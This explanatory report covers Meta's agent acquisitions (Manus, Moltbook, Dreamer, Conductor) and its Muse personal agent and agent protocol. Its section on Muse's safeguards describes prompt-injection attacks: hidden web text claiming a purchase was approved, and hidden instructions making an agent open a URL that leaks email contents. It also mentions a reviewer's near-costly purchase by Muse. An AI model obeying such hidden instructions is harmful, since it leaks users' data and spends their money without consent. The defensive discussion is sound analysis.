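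By early September Manus was running independently again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). TechNode calls the purchase "proposed" and Deutscher calls it "attempted", which suggests that China stopped the deal before Meta took over. The other evidence points to a completed purchase. Manus dated the affected data from the day Meta acquired the company, and Meta cut Manus off from its data systems in June, which would have been unnecessary if the two companies' systems had never been connected.

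A government can't fully reverse a completed deal. Meta could return the shares and delete the files, but its engineers had more than five months to see how Manus worked. Meta has not said whether they learned anything useful.

### Who owns Manus now

Manus belongs to Butterfly Effect, a private company that Meta no longer owns. On October 8, 2026, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, reports that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round and that existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part.

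The company did not publish its valuation, but Bloomberg had reported in September that it expected about $4 billion. At that valuation, $500 million would buy about an eighth of the company. The founders, staff and earlier investors presumably hold most of the rest, but Butterfly Effect has not said how much each owns. Benchmark, the American firm that invested in 2025, is not among the investors named in October.

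It is also unclear whether Meta got its money back. The buyback plan reported in June would have returned roughly what Meta had paid. In October AsiaOne described the purchase as unwound and called three members of the buyback group existing investors, which fits a completed buyback. But all three had owned shares before Meta's purchase, so AsiaOne might have called them that even if the buyback hadn't been completed. The October funding was only about a quarter of the price, so it can't have covered the repayment by itself, and Manus said it would use the money to keep expanding and hiring.

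Meta probably recovered most of the $2 billion. HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent had presumably received part of that money when Meta bought Manus, so they could return it more easily than a new buyer could raise it. They also had a strong reason to buy Manus back, because $2 billion was now a bargain. In June, The Information reported that Manus's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $500 million, five times the rate when Meta bought it. Barchart, however, warned Meta's shareholders that the company might have to write off the whole sum.

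If the $2 billion buyback and $4 billion valuation figures are both right, Meta missed a large gain even with full repayment, because investors valued the company at twice the buyback price a few months later.

### What Dreamer let people build

David Singleton, Hugo Barra and Nicholas Jitkoff founded Dreamer in 2024. Singleton had been chief technology officer of the payment company Stripe and before that a vice-president of engineering for Google's Android phone software. Barra had also worked on Android, then at the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, and then at Meta, where he ran the virtual-reality business until 2021. Jitkoff had helped design Google's Chrome OS, an operating system for laptops.

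According to heise's *Meta Platforms strengthens AI initiative with return of notable former employees*, they used this experience to build what Barra called an operating system for agents. An operating system handles the screen, storage and network so that each app's developer doesn't have to write software for them. Dreamer aimed to do something similar for agents, so that people who couldn't program could make them.

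According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, a Dreamer user said what she wanted, and an agent called Sidekick built an app for it within minutes. People who wanted to change how the app worked could use a second, more detailed coding agent. A runner, for example, might ask for an app that reads her training plan every evening, checks the weather, and moves her long run if rain is forecast.

Dreamer's users made agents to manage email, plan trips, help with studying and track health goals. They could also find and adapt agents that other people had made. The founders had expected a marketplace where developers made agents and everyone else used them, but almost every user built some, according to the newsletter The Neuron.

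Agents on Dreamer could also pass work to each other. Barra demonstrated a news agent sending an article to another agent that kept a reading list. This example is modest, but it is closer to the coordination of "complex tasks" that Vishal Shah praised in Moltbook than most of what happened there.

When Meta became interested, Dreamer's public test version had been out for about a month and had thousands of users, according to Singleton. The company had 17 people, including the founders.

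### How Meta got Dreamer's team without buying the company

Singleton showed the product to Zuckerberg early in 2026. Nat Friedman, MSL's head of products, also saw a demonstration, according to The Decoder's *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer's entire team to bolster its lagging AI agent ambitions*. Singleton said they all shared a vision of billions of people making their own software.

Alexandr Wang told his staff about the deal in a post on the morning of March 23. The team would join MSL to work on agents and related projects, according to a paraphrase of the post in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026). Dreamer confirmed on its website that it was also licensing its technology to Meta, as PYMNTS's *Meta Recruits Dreamer Team to Scale Personalized AI Agents* reported.

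Meta licensed Dreamer's technology and hired staff from the company but did not buy it, although people often say it did. Dreamer remained a separate legal entity, and Meta's licence was non-exclusive, so Dreamer could license the same technology to someone else.

The mistake appears even in Meta's own records. On the April results call, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler referred to "Dreamer which you recently acquired", and Zuckerberg did not correct him. But Zuckerberg was answering a long question about the future of agents and had no particular reason to correct a legal detail.

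The difference may not have mattered much to Meta in practice. Meta hired everyone who understood the technology and got permission to use what they had built. Dreamer kept the right to sell licences but had no team to improve the product or support new customers. The Decoder thought that Meta chose this form to avoid scrutiny from competition authorities, and that it wanted the people more than the technology. The non-exclusive licence supports the second point, because a company that badly wanted the software would have tried to keep it from its rivals.

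A licence with hiring is also harder to reverse than an ordinary purchase, because a government can order a buyer to give back a company but can't easily make 17 people return to their old jobs. That structure would not necessarily have saved the Manus deal, though. China's exit bans applied to the founders themselves and would have had the same effect if Meta had hired them individually.

Neither company disclosed the price. SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg, reported that Dreamer's backers would get more than they had invested. They had put in $56 million in November 2024, in a round that valued the company at $500 million. A payout of just over $56 million would be about $3.3 million per team member, several times what Facebook paid for engineers around 2011. Meta may have paid less if Dreamer still had some of its investors' money, or much more if the backers made a good profit.

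One of those backers was Wang, who had invested his own money in Dreamer in 2024, before he joined Meta. Singleton publicly thanked him for helping to build the company. If Wang still held his stake in March 2026, he stood to gain from a deal that brought the team into his own division. His involvement is a simpler explanation than a grand plan for how Meta noticed such a young company. It does not mean the deal was a bad one for Meta, since Zuckerberg had seen the product himself and liked it.

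### Whether the three deals fit together

The deals differed in size and in legal form:

| | Manus | Moltbook | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 29, 2025 | Announced March 10, 2026 | March 23, 2026 |
| Legal form | Purchase of the company, later reversed | Purchase of the site from Octane AI | Non-exclusive licence, with hiring of the team |
| Price | Reportedly more than $2 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but more than backers had invested |
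| What Meta got | A working agent, its team and paying users | Two founders and a forum | 17 people and the right to use their software |
| What Meta still has | No ownership, and possibly its money back | The site and whatever rights came with it | The licence, and those of the team who have stayed |

The products seem to complement each other. Suppose you want a cheap flight to Lisbon in May. Manus could search the airlines today and write a comparison. Dreamer could build a small app that checks the fares every morning and tells you when one drops below $400. On Moltbook, your agent could ask other agents whether they had seen any good fares. It would probably get a comment within a minute, but that comment may well be spam advertising a cryptocurrency.

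But Meta can't have planned this set when it bought Manus, because Moltbook opened a month later and Dreamer had not yet released its test version. At most, Meta could have started with a working agent, noticed what was missing, and added the other pieces as they appeared.

There is little sign that Meta did this either. Its press statement about Moltbook did not mention Manus, and Meta announced no plan to connect the two, although it owned Manus at the time. Moltbook and Dreamer also overlapped. Dreamer's agents could already work together, so Meta did not need Moltbook to connect them. They would have needed a directory only to deal with agents from outside Dreamer.

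Reporters disagreed about which deals belonged together. Less than two weeks after Meta announced it was buying Moltbook, The Decoder called the Dreamer deal Meta's second move in agents that year, after Manus, and left Moltbook out. SiliconANGLE included Moltbook, which it called "strangely fascinating", but did not explain what Moltbook would add to the other two. People seem to have grouped the deals into a set after the fact.

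The three companies shared a general aim with Zuckerberg, who wanted agents that ordinary people could use. On the April call he said that OpenClaw gave an exciting glimpse of what was possible, but that only hundreds of thousands of people, or perhaps a few million, could set it up. He wanted something for billions, and said there were not many agents he would want to give to his mother. Manus and Dreamer suited this aim because users only had to describe what they wanted. Moltbook suited it least because most of its members ran on OpenClaw, which he thought was too hard to install.

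Zuckerberg's answer covered agents for people and for businesses, but not agents that meet or find each other. Meta had bought Moltbook seven weeks earlier, and if it did so to fill that gap, this answer would have been a natural place to mention such agents.

The Dreamer deal is more useful as evidence about hiring. Moltbook's founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr, were due to start at MSL on March 16, and Dreamer's team joined the same division a week later, also to work on agents. Wang was evidently recruiting people with experience of agents that month, and the Moltbook deal makes much more sense as part of that effort than as an addition to a set of products.

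Meta could presumably have done with Moltbook as it did with Dreamer, hiring the founders and paying Octane AI for a licence. But a licence is less useful to a buyer when the deal is too small to interest a competition authority, so buying Moltbook outright doesn't show that Meta especially wanted the site.

### What losing Manus changed

Meta still owned Manus when it bought Moltbook, so the purchase was not a response to losing it. China's review had been going on for about two months, and Meta may already have worried about the outcome, but Moltbook had no agent of its own and would not have helped replace Manus. Dreamer's team would have been much more useful if Meta lost Manus, because they knew how to build agents for the general public and had no obvious connection to China. Nobody at Meta has publicly given this as a reason for hiring them.

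Meta lost little money for a company of its size. Even at the higher rate reported in June, Manus's annual revenue equalled about a quarter of 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The greater loss was time, since in December Meta had an agent that people were already paying for, and by June it was telling its own staff to stop using it.

Deutscher writes that Meta stepped up its own work on agents after the Manus deal was reversed, and that this work produced Muse, the personal agent it launched in August. Losing Manus probably made that work more urgent, but Meta would likely have built its own agent anyway. Zuckerberg told investors in April that agents get better when one company develops everything from the data centres to the models and the agents, and Meta had released its first MSL model, Muse Spark, earlier that month. Manus's strength was the software around the model, which is only one part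 of what Zuckerberg described.

The reversal also left Meta with a well-funded competitor. In early October, shortly before announcing its new funding, Manus released a new version of its agent. It added Cue, which gives an agent its own phone number, email account and digital wallet, with a budget set by the user. Users can also create a message board where their Cue agents work together on complicated tasks. Manus therefore had a small forum for agents after leaving Meta, without Moltbook's help. All the agents on a board work for the same person, so nobody has to check who owns them, which is Moltbook's hardest problem.

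## What Meta released afterwards: Muse, business agents and Moltbook's own fate

When Manus launched its message board for agents in October 2026, Meta had owned Moltbook, a much larger one, for about seven months without doing anything visible with it. Meta was putting its effort into its own agents. On April 29, seven weeks after the Moltbook announcement, Meta (2026) told investors that it was building a personal agent to help people reach their goals and a business agent for entrepreneurs and companies. Its statement about Moltbook had mentioned the same two groups, "people and businesses". By mid-September, Meta had released both agents.

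| Date in 2026 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| April 8 | Released Muse Spark, MSL's first language model |
| June | Launched Meta Business Agent |
| August | Launched Muse Code, an agent for programmers |
| September 8 | Launched Muse, its personal agent, in the United States |
| Early September | Bought Stilla, a Swedish start-up, to improve its business agents |
| September 28 | Announced Meta Enterprise Platform |
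| October | Promoted a standard for contact between personal agents and companies |
| Early November | Bought Conductor, which made an app for running several coding agents |
| December 7 | Launched Muse in the European Union |

### Moltbook under Meta

In March, Vishal Shah told Meta's staff that Moltbook's users could stay temporarily. The site was still running in early December, but that doesn't necessarily mean Meta has plans for it. A forum of short text posts costs little to run, especially when the agents' owners pay for the models that write the posts. Facebook also left FriendFeed online after buying it in 2009 to hire its staff.

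The only clear change to Moltbook since the sale is that its terms of service were revised in March. Owners still claim their agents by posting on X. If Meta were turning Moltbook into a registry for its own products, it would probably have moved those claims to Facebook or Instagram accounts by now. Meta doesn't appear to have announced any new security measures or identity checks for the site.

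Moltbook's counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents on June 6, up from 2.8 million at some point in February. Registrations had almost stopped, though the site had reached 1.5 million in its first week. The number of agents with a verified owner grew much faster, from about 16,000 at the start of February to 206,839 in June. Some of that growth probably came before the sale, while Moltbook was still in the news, so it may not all be due to Meta.

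Neither number measures how many agents still use the site. Most of the early agents that Li followed stopped posting within two weeks, and their accounts presumably stayed in the total. Moltbook also still had trouble keeping out non-agents. On July 29, chillbot, a much simpler kind of program, posted "I appreciate gaming but I liked anime on weekends".

### What Muse does

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) called Muse the world's first personal AI agent "built for everyone". The claim was overstated, since Manus had launched personal agents seven months earlier, while Meta still owned it. Muse was also available only to adults in the United States at first, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

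Muse came out on September 8, not in August as Veiga writes. The confusion may come from a 6,500-word essay that Zuckerberg published in August. In it, he promised everyone an agent that would work around the clock on their health, career, finances and hobbies. Critics called the essay fantastical.

People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, much as they would a friend. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Muse also works on the web and that Meta planned to bring it to its glasses. Muse can do small jobs, such as sending an email, but Meta also wants people to give it long-term goals.

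If you tell Muse you want to run a half marathon in May, it draws up a training plan and fits the runs around your other appointments. It keeps working after you close the app and may suggest new shoes without being asked. If you agree, it can open a browser, compare shops, fill in the order form and pay. Muse remembers preferences, so you should only have to tell it once that you have wide feet.

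Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse personal AI*, reports that Muse also connects to its user's Facebook and Instagram profiles. It can, for example, turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, whereas an agent from a company without a social network would need the user to provide the recipe. Zuckerberg told investors in January that much of an agent's value would come from this kind of personal context, and Muse is the first Meta agent for the general public that clearly uses it.

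The Muse agent launched on a model called Muse Spark. In July, Meta (2026) told investors that version 1.1 of the model was efficient and particularly good at operating a computer and using tools. Other developers can use it through a public interface. Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, in the third quarter. Zuckerberg called it "our first frontier model", meaning one of the most capable anywhere, which implies that Muse Spark was not one. A personal agent apparently doesn't need the best model to attract users, although a weaker model will presumably make more mistakes.

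### Limits on what Muse can do alone

An agent that can read your email and spend your money can do a lot of damage, so Meta put several barriers around Muse. Each user's agent and data are kept in a separate virtual machine, which is software that behaves like its own computer but shares hardware with other virtual machines. An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's computer, where a mistake could delete the owner's files. A mistake by Muse should affect only its virtual machine, unless the mistake is an email or a payment.

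A separate system called Sentinel sits between the virtual machine and the internet to catch those. It distinguishes between reading and writing, allows low-risk tasks, and requires the user's approval for anything important. For instance, Muse could look up fares to Denver by itself but would need your approval to buy the ticket. The permissions also expire, so letting Muse use an account today shouldn't give it permanent access.

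Payments go through Link, a Stripe service that stores people's card details for online checkouts. According to Constantin, Meta stores passwords and card numbers where Muse can't read them, so a dishonest web page can't trick Muse into revealing them. Constantin also says the system records every action.

ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (2026), an automated summary of a newsletter, adds that Muse's requests for approval appear outside the chat. If that is right, it is a sensible defence against prompt injection. Hidden text on a web page might make Muse write that you have already agreed to a purchase, but it couldn't approve the purchase for you.

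The barriers still depend heavily on the user, and someone who gets ten requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Letting an agent open web pages also carries risk. A hidden instruction could tell it to open a web address that contains part of your email, which would send that text to whoever runs the site. Sentinel would have to recognise that this apparent request to read a page would also send out data.

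An approval step also prevents a bad purchase only if the person notices the mistake. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes a reviewer's near miss with Muse. One such story is weak evidence of how often Muse goes wrong, but it is consistent with the results of Visa's test of personal agents that autumn.

### The promise about advertising

Meta told users that Muse would contain no ads and that it would keep their conversations out of its advertising systems. This was a large promise for an advertising company. Constantin points out that the promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system". The virtual machines run on Meta's computers, so Meta could change the policy without rebuilding anything.

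Meta planned to add a confidential version later in 2026 that would prevent it from seeing what happens inside a user's virtual machine, which would make the promise much harder to break. With the version Meta launched in September, users have to rely on its word. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the private messaging app Signal, contributed to the design that keeps users' data separate, according to Hutchinson. Users can opt out of letting Meta train its models on what they do with Muse, which suggests that Meta uses this data unless they object.

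The promise also covers less than it might seem to, because many online shops already send Meta records of their sales to learn whether their ads worked. If Muse buys running shoes from such a shop, the sale could reach Meta's advertising systems even if the conversation about the shoes never does.

Hutchinson expected trust to be a serious problem for Muse because people would have to give Meta even more personal information. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026) raised the same doubt two weeks after the launch, along with the question of whether anyone would pay.

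### How many people use it

Muse reached the top of the App Store rankings within ten days, despite doubts about privacy. On October 21, six weeks after the launch, Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. About a quarter of them used it every day, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Muse therefore had roughly 48 times as many accounts in October as Moltbook had verified agents in June.

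Zuckerberg also said this was more than twice Threads' starting level. Osmonbekov treats this as a comparison of account numbers, but that can't be right, because Threads attracted 100 million sign-ups in its first five days in 2023. Zuckerberg may have been comparing the share of users who came back every day.

Muse has fewer regular users than accounts. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, when more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. The larger group may include people who only read Muse's suggestions. If the data come from about the same time as Zuckerberg's announcement, most people who set up an agent were not using it in a typical week. That is common with a free app that gets a lot of publicity, and 3 million active users is still far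 more than Moltbook ever had.

Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Forter's holiday-season average of $218 per agent order supports that figure, although it covers other companies' agents too. Zuckerberg said people bought so much in the first week that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits. He didn't say what the limits had been, so his account shows only that people spent more than Meta had expected.

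Meta has since offered Muse in more countries. EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026) reported in November that people in Singapore could use it to research products and compare prices. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on December 7. Its examples included booking a ski weekend in the French Alps and finding clothes in Milan from saved Instagram videos.

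### What Muse costs and what it might earn

Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use or more advanced models. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, which gives the company a reason to keep the basic version free.

Zuckerberg said Meta earned several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and that he expected Muse to eventually earn more per user. He gave no rate for the fee. If Meta took 5% of a $200 purchase, it would earn $10, so a user would have to make 30 such purchases a year, or about one every 12 days, to bring in $300. That seems like a lot for most households. Meta would need a higher rate, many smaller purchases as well, or many paying subscribers.

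Muse is also expensive to run, because an agent that spends an hour comparing hotels uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question. Meta spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centres and other long-term assets in the third quarter of 2026, and $2.1 billion more cash left the company than came in. This spending supports Meta's existing apps and all of its AI work, including Muse. According to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the October call, Zuckerberg wanted to make Muse's use of computing ten times more efficient within a year and thought it could become highly profitable within several years.

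### Business agents, Stilla and Conductor

Meta launched its business agent before its personal one. Meta Business Agent, which came out in June, lets companies automate replies to customers' direct messages. Meta developed it from agents it had been testing since 2025.

In September Meta bought Stilla to improve these agents. MediaPost's *Meta Acquires Swedish AI Startup To Boost Automated Business Messaging* (2026), citing Axios, reported that Meta planned to use Stilla's team and technology. Later that month Meta (2026) announced Meta Enterprise Platform, a new operation to help businesses use AI, and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to lead it.

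If Meta hired Schlicht and Parr mainly for their experience at Octane AI, business agents would have been an obvious place for them. The purchase of Stilla doesn't show whether Meta put them there or gave them other work, since it may have put them there and still needed more people.

Meta bought Conductor, whose app let programmers run several coding agents at once, each in its own copy of a project, so that one could fix a bug while another wrote tests. The agents came from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Conductor launched the app in July 2025, and Meta did not disclose the price of the purchase, according to *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026).

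Conductor's agents worked side by side for one engineer, which is much more practical coordination than most of what happened on Moltbook. It is also easier to arrange, because the engineer owns all the agents and none of them has to work out whether to trust another.

Meta treated Conductor's product differently from Moltbook. Conductor stopped accepting new users on November 4, the day the news broke, and planned to close its online service 16 days later. Its desktop app will get new models and important fixes only until early 2027. This looks like a typical acqui-hire. Moltbook has lasted longer, but it is a forum for agents that Meta could leave running with little attention. Conductor's online service stored customers' work and would have needed proper support.

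Charlie Holtz, Conductor's chief executive, said his team would work at MSL with Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang and would have something new to show early in 2027. Nobody has given a comparable account of what Moltbook's founders were going to do.

### Whether personal and business agents can talk to each other

By October Meta had a personal agent and a business agent, and both worked in WhatsApp. Meta does not appear to have announced a direct connection between them. Instead, it has backed a public standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, which its supporters call "Poppy". Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told analysts that Meta was developing the protocol with partners including Walmart and the shop-software company Shopify.

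The protocol responds to a problem Muse caused, since some shops don't want the agent clicking through their web pages. ClawBeat reports that Amazon quickly blocked Muse, citing data security. A shop that can't control an agent must either block it or let it do anything the customer could do. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Meta's attempts in early October to reassure online sellers about how its agents use their websites.

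The protocol gives companies choices between those extremes. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show a guest's reservations only after the guest signs in, and accept a booking only with the guest's approval. One of the examples on the protocol's website involves an invented clothes shop, Manzanita, and a customer whose jacket isn't warm enough. The customer asks a personal agent called Atlas to return it:

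1. Atlas looks for a small file at a standard address on Manzanita's website. The file gives the shop's name, explains how customers sign in, and says where to reach the shop's own agent.
2. Atlas checks that the sign-in service named in the file really does work for Manzanita.
3. Atlas writes to the shop's agent and asks about a return.
4. When the shop's agent needs to see the order, the customer signs in on Manzanita's own page and decides whether Atlas may only view the account or also make changes.
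5. The two agents arrange the return. The customer or the shop can later withdraw Atlas's access.

The file resembles the "agent card" in Google's Agent2Agent standard. Each company publishes its own details, and the protocol has no central list like Moltbook's directory, so Atlas has to know or find Manzanita's web address first.

That arrangement changes who has power over sales. In March, Sarah Perez of TechCrunch suggested that whoever ran a directory of agents could decide which ones talked to each other. Under this protocol, the maker of the personal agent has much of that influence, because the agent chooses which shops to contact. Osmonbekov similarly argues that Muse could give Meta more say over where people spend their money. For that, Meta would need a popular agent, which it already has, rather than its own directory.

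The protocol handles identity more simply than Moltbook did. It identifies a company by its web domain and a customer by their existing account with the shop. Both sides also state whether a person or an AI is speaking. The protocol relies on them to tell the truth, but this matters much less to a shop than it did to Moltbook, as long as the right customer has signed in. The protocol leaves payments to later extensions. It also has no scores for good behaviour, so Atlas couldn't use it to find out whether Manzanita usually pays refunds on time.

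The protocol also covers only dealings between a person's agent and a company, so it doesn't help your agent arrange dinner with a friend's agent. Meta hasn't built anything like Moltbook where Muse agents can meet, either. According to Constantin, Meta put each user's agent in a separate virtual machine partly so that agents can't reach one another. Two Muse agents might still exchange emails on their owners' behalf.

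Personal and business agents can therefore talk to each other in principle, but there is little sign that many do. The example on the protocol's website uses version 0.1, an early draft, and fictional companies. Li expected adoption to be "uneven" because companies worry about losing their direct relationship with customers. She thought more would join once agents had shown they could operate safely. In the last week of November, most agent orders on Forter's network still went through ordinary web pages.

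Li also said Meta expected the market to move away from agents that navigate every website "like a human". She described a future in which businesses provide their own ways for agents to connect to them. That is much closer to what commentators imagined when Meta bought Moltbook than anything Meta had released by then, but it doesn't require a forum.

### No public link to Moltbook

No public statement appears to connect Moltbook's founders, code or directory with Muse, Meta Business Agent or the Personal Agent Protocol. Neither the protocol's home page nor ABC News's report on Muse's launch mentions Moltbook. There is also no public account of what Schlicht and Parr have worked on since March, or confirmation that they are still at Meta. Meta's workforce shrank by 15% in the year to September 30, so the two may have left.

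The dates would have allowed them to contribute, since they were due to start at MSL almost six months before Muse came out, and the protocol came later still. Schlicht's earlier thinking about agent identity would also have helped anyone design a way for agents to sign in.

However, the finished products take little from Moltbook's design. Schlicht wanted an agent to carry its Moltbook identity everywhere, but the protocol has the customer sign in with each company, using a login method that websites relied on long before Moltbook existed. Muse keeps agents apart rather than bringing them together as Moltbook did. Meta would also have had little reason to reuse Moltbook's hastily made code.

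Other recruits had more relevant experience for Muse. Dreamer's team had already built a product that let ordinary people make their own agents, and Manus had given Meta several months with a working agent. This doesn't prove who built Muse, but the product's links to Dreamer and Manus are easier to see than its link to Moltbook.
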